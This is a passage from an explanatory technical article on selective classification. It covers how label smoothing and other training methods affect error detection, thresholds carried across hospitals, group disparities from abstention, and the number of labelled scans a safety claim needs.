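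Xia and colleagues trained two networks on ImageNet, a 50-layer convolutional network and a small Vision Transformer, and a third on Cityscapes to label every pixel of street scenes. They varied only the smoothing strength $\alpha$ between runs and left out mixup, which also alters the labels. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the models answered every input. As coverage fell, the smoothed models soon had higher error rates than those trained with cross-entropy, and a larger $\alpha$ widened the gap. At a tolerance of 1% error on ImageNet, every smoothed model had coverage close to zero. In one street scene, both kinds of model labelled part of a pavement as road, but only the one trained with cross-entropy was clearly uncertain about it.

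Shifted data made the problem worse. The researchers mixed 40,000 ordinary ImageNet images with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and kept only the 10% of each model's predictions with the highest confidence. The table gives the error rate on those predictions, with the rate for the sketches among them in brackets.

| Training | Convolutional network | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.8% (6.4%) | 1.4% (6.3%) |
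| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 5.2% (17.8%) | 2.9% (11.9%) |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 8.5% (24.1%) | 3.9% (13.9%) |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 10.0% (27.4%) | 6.0% (20.0%) |

The smoothed models also accepted more sketches. With the convolutional network, the number accepted rose from 1,148 to 2,362 as $\alpha$ increased from 0 to 0.3. The penalty was meant to make the model more cautious, but it had the opposite effect on the most confident answers, which are the ones a hospital would act on.

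Logit normalisation repairs much of the damage after training. It replaces the softmax confidence with the largest logit divided by the overall size of the logits $z$:

$$g(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\bigl(\sum_k |z_k|^p\bigr)^{1/p}}$$

The developer picks the power $p$ that gives the lowest AURC on validation data. The method first subtracts the average logit, though this made little difference in the experiments. Logits of 4 and 1 give the same softmax confidence as logits of 8 and 5, but with $p = 2$ the normalised scores are 0.97 and 0.85. At the same softmax confidence, a higher top logit gives a lower score, and in a smoothed network predictions with higher top logits are more likely to be wrong. Normalisation brought the smoothed models close to the others. It barely helped models trained with cross-entropy, because their top logits give no extra information about errors beyond softmax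 confidence.

The normalised score is not a probability, so the hospital cannot compare it with a 1% limit derived from costs. The hospital has to find the threshold on labelled data instead, which makes the threshold specific to the place those data came from.

The same damage appeared on CIFAR-100 and, less strongly, on two small tables of customer data. Many models that developers download may also have it. Label smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that researchers do not always mention it in their papers. Xia and colleagues found it in the training recipes of many accurate public models that others had reported to be poor at selective classification.

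### Other methods that improve calibration but not error detection

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) had already reported this effect in several methods. The table gives its results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. The AUC is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one. The paper does not give an ECE for label smoothing alongside the others.

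| Training | ECE | AUC for detecting errors | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.1% | 90.8% | 9.9 |
| Focal loss | 1.6% | 90.7% | 10.7 |
| Mixup | 3.0% | 86.9% | 15.1 |
| Label smoothing | – | 81.9% | 24.5 |

Focal loss removed more than half of the calibration error but did not make the model's mistakes easier to detect. Mixup and label smoothing made mistakes harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues found that both methods lower the confidence of correct answers, which brings average confidence closer to accuracy but makes the confidence of right and wrong answers overlap more. A temperature fitted on validation data did not improve detection either, and even the best temperature for the test set made a negligible difference.

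The case against mixup is weaker on CIFAR-100, where it had a slightly lower AURC than cross-entropy with three of the four networks. With two of those three, the gain came from higher accuracy, because mixup's AURC was further than cross-entropy's from the best value possible at each model's accuracy. All of these tests used in-distribution data.

Their remedy is to look for flat minima, weight settings where small changes barely affect the loss. They report that this lowers confidence on wrong answers while keeping it high on right ones. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), a follow-up, extends the criticism to methods for detecting unrelated inputs. Many of these methods also made wrong answers on familiar classes harder to detect.

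*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) also tests error detection on shifted data. It argues against comparing methods by AUC alone, because a training method that changes the network also changes which answers are wrong. A method can raise its AUC by adding many obvious errors, whereas AURC counts those extra errors against the method. For example, ConfidNet, which trains an add-on to estimate the probability the network gave to the correct class, had beaten Monte Carlo dropout by AUC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Dropout had the lower (better) AURC on both because it also made the classifier more accurate.

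None of the specialised methods tested beat plain softmax confidence, with or without dropout, across the whole range of shifts. Methods for detecting unrelated inputs were best only when the inputs were very different from the training data. The table shows AURC, the error rate on accepted patches averaged over all levels of coverage, as a percentage on Camelyon17.

| Confidence score | Training hospitals | Unseen hospital |
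|---|---|---|
| Softmax, convolutional network | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, convolutional network | 0.7% | 15.1% |
| ConfidNet, convolutional network | 0.5% | 13.2% |
| Softmax, Vision Transformer | 0.01% | 6.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, Vision Transformer | 0.005% | 30.4% |

A developer who chose by the results at the training hospitals would pick the Vision Transformer with dropout, which was by far the worst of the five at the unseen hospital. Part of every increase in AURC comes from lower accuracy rather than worse ranking, and results on this dataset varied widely between runs. Batch normalisation may explain some of the convolutional network's decline, but Vision Transformers don't normally use it. ConfidNet scored best among these convolutional models at the unseen hospital, but on new camera sites in iWildCam its AURC was 14.4%, compared with 7.0% for the softmax.

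Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding affects strict confidence thresholds. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a confidence of 99.999999% to exactly 100%, so the highest-confidence predictions tie and cannot be ranked. This happened to 82% of the Vision Transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers raised the AUC for detecting errors from 86% to 95%. Temperature scaling with a temperature above 1 also reduces the rounding, a benefit unrelated to calibration.

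### A threshold from another hospital

Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the training hospital, where accepted answers are wrong 0.5% of the time, and a second hospital then uses the same threshold. The loss is still 100 for an error and 1 for a referral.

| Policy | Accepted, per 1,000 scans | Errors among them | Referred | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer every scan | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
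| Threshold at the training hospital | 800 | 4 | 200 | 600 |
| Same threshold at the second hospital | 600 | 30 | 400 | 3,400 |

The threshold saves 40% at the first hospital, but at the second it costs 3.4 times as much as referring every scan. The model's confidence fell at the second hospital, so it accepted fewer scans, but the fall was too small. The hospital could see the drop in coverage without any labels, but could not tell from it whether the error rate on accepted scans had stayed at 0.5% or risen to 5%, because unlabelled scans can be consistent with both. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap between actual and ideal selection grew with the severity of corruption on CIFAR-10-C and on Camelyon17's unseen hospital.

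A stricter threshold would protect the second hospital only if the model were less confident in its errors there than in its correct answers. It would also make the first hospital refer scans that the model gets right, just as calibrating in advance for shifted data can worsen calibration on unshifted data.

Even within one hospital, the cases a model handles may differ from those the developer checked it on. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) proves that a calibrated score stays calibrated on selected cases if the selection depends only on the score, possibly with some randomness. Calibration can fail if the selection uses other information about the outcome. For example, a model might assign a 0.8% chance of error to each of 1,000 scans and make 8 errors. If radiologists read the 500 easiest scans themselves, and those contain only one of the errors, the model is wrong on 7 of the remaining 500.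 Its error rate is then 1.4%, above the 1% limit, although neither the model nor the patients have changed.

### Patients whom abstention harms

When a model accepts only the answers in which it is most confident, its average error rate can fall while the error rate for some patients rises.

| Patients | Accuracy if it answers everything | Accepted answers | Errors among them | Accuracy on accepted answers |
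|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 older patients | 95% | 600 | 6 | 99% |
| 100 younger patients | 70% | 40 | 16 | 60% |
| All 1,000 | 92.5% | 640 | 22 | 96.6% |

Abstaining raises overall accuracy by four points but lowers it by ten points for the younger patients. This can happen if the model relies on a shortcut that predicts the wrong answer in this smaller group. The model is then confident in its errors on those patients, so a confidence threshold mostly removes correct answers.

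Jones and colleagues (2020) showed this effect in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* and attributed it to how the model's confidence is distributed within each group. They call the failure insidious because average accuracy usually improves, so the system appears to work. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) reports that the disparities arise where the data contain spurious correlations, and that a group's accuracy without abstention is a strong indicator of how the group will fare with it.

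Abstention can work well when a model is already equally accurate in all groups. GroupDRO is one way to move towards equal accuracy by training for the worst group, but it requires knowing the groups. It also doesn't settle how much unequal coverage should matter. In the table, the model refers 60% of the younger patients and a third of the older ones, so younger patients would wait longer for a diagnosis even if every accepted answer were right.

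The benefit of abstention can also vary between diagnoses. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested a model that combines several kinds of patient data to recognise 25 clinical conditions. Rejecting the model's least confident predictions often left its ability to rank patients unchanged or made it worse. Abstention tended to help less for conditions with a larger calibration error among the patients who had them, and for some it made performance worse.

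That result is consistent with the evidence that recalibration does not change rankings. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model can be badly underconfident about every one of them and still have a low overall ECE, because the other 98% dominate the average. Calibration measured on the rare class can therefore indicate poor selection when overall ECE does not. The finding is a correlation across conditions, so it does not show that improving calibration on the rare class would fix the selection.

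### How many labelled scans a safety claim needs

To check that accepted answers have a low error rate, a hospital has to label some of them. Suppose it labels $n$ accepted scans at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. To rule out an error rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

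This comes to about 300 scans for an error rate of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. Each error the hospital finds raises the number.

| Errors found | Labelled scans needed to rule out 1% | Labelled scans needed to rule out 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

A safe model can easily fail the smallest test, which requires no errors in 3,000 scans. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. Rabanser and Papernot use a general bound on sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With a bound of that kind, estimating an error rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million scans.

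The scans must be ones the model would accept, so if coverage is 20%, the hospital has to collect 15,000 scans to get 3,000. They also have to be reasonably independent, so 3,000 patches from a handful of tissue slides do not count as 3,000 cases. And the labels have to be more reliable than the model. If 1% are wrong, a perfect model would appear to make about 30 errors in 3,000 scans.

Each claim about an error rate needs its own labelled data. A hospital that wants to rule out a 0.1% error rate for each of four age groups on each of three scanners needs about 36,000 labelled scans. A new hospital has to collect its own set unless it can justify assuming that its patients and equipment are similar enough to those at the first hospital.

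Finding a serious failure takes far fewer labels than confirming safety. In the first example, the model predicted a 0.5% error rate on the clear scans, but the true rate was 3%. On average, 300 of those scans would contain nine errors instead of the one or two predicted. The hospital could detect this by sending a random sample of 300 accepted scans to a radiologist. Those referrals would cost as much as three errors.

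### When imperfect estimates still help

No measuring instrument is perfect, and a hospital may reasonably prefer a rough warning to none. Whether it is better off depends on what it would do without the estimates. If a selective classifier has coverage $c$ and selective risk $r$, its average cost per scan is

$$100\,r\,c + (1 - c)$$

Referring every scan costs 1 per scan, so the classifier saves money only if $r$ is below 1%. If the hospital would otherwise act on every answer, it would pay 5 per scan at 95% accuracy. Referring a scan then helps whenever the model has more than a 1% chance of being wrong on it. A rough uncertainty estimate that picks out some of the errors would be a clear improvement, although referring every scan might be better still.

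Often there are too many cases for people to review them all. Suppose a radiologist has time to read 200 of 1,000 scans, and the model makes 50 errors. If she picks scans at random, she will see about 10 of the errors. If she reads the 200 scans where the model is least confident, and these contain 30 of the errors, she will see three times as many. This doesn't require calibrated probabilities or a confidence threshold that carries over from another hospital, because she only uses the model's confidence to rank the scans. It helps as long as the ranking is better than chance on the new scans.

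The cost of an error also determines how accurate an estimate must be. If an error costs 5 instead of 100, the hospital should accept any answer with less than a 20% chance of being wrong. An estimate of 0.5% when the true chance is 3% then still leads to the right decision.

Imperfect uncertainty estimates are hardest to justify when they let a hospital stop checking scans. If a radiologist still reads every scan and the model's confidence only determines the order, a confident mistake delays a diagnosis. But nobody may notice the mistake if the hospital uses the same confidence to let 600 scans bypass her, and the hospital must show that those 600 answers are safe.
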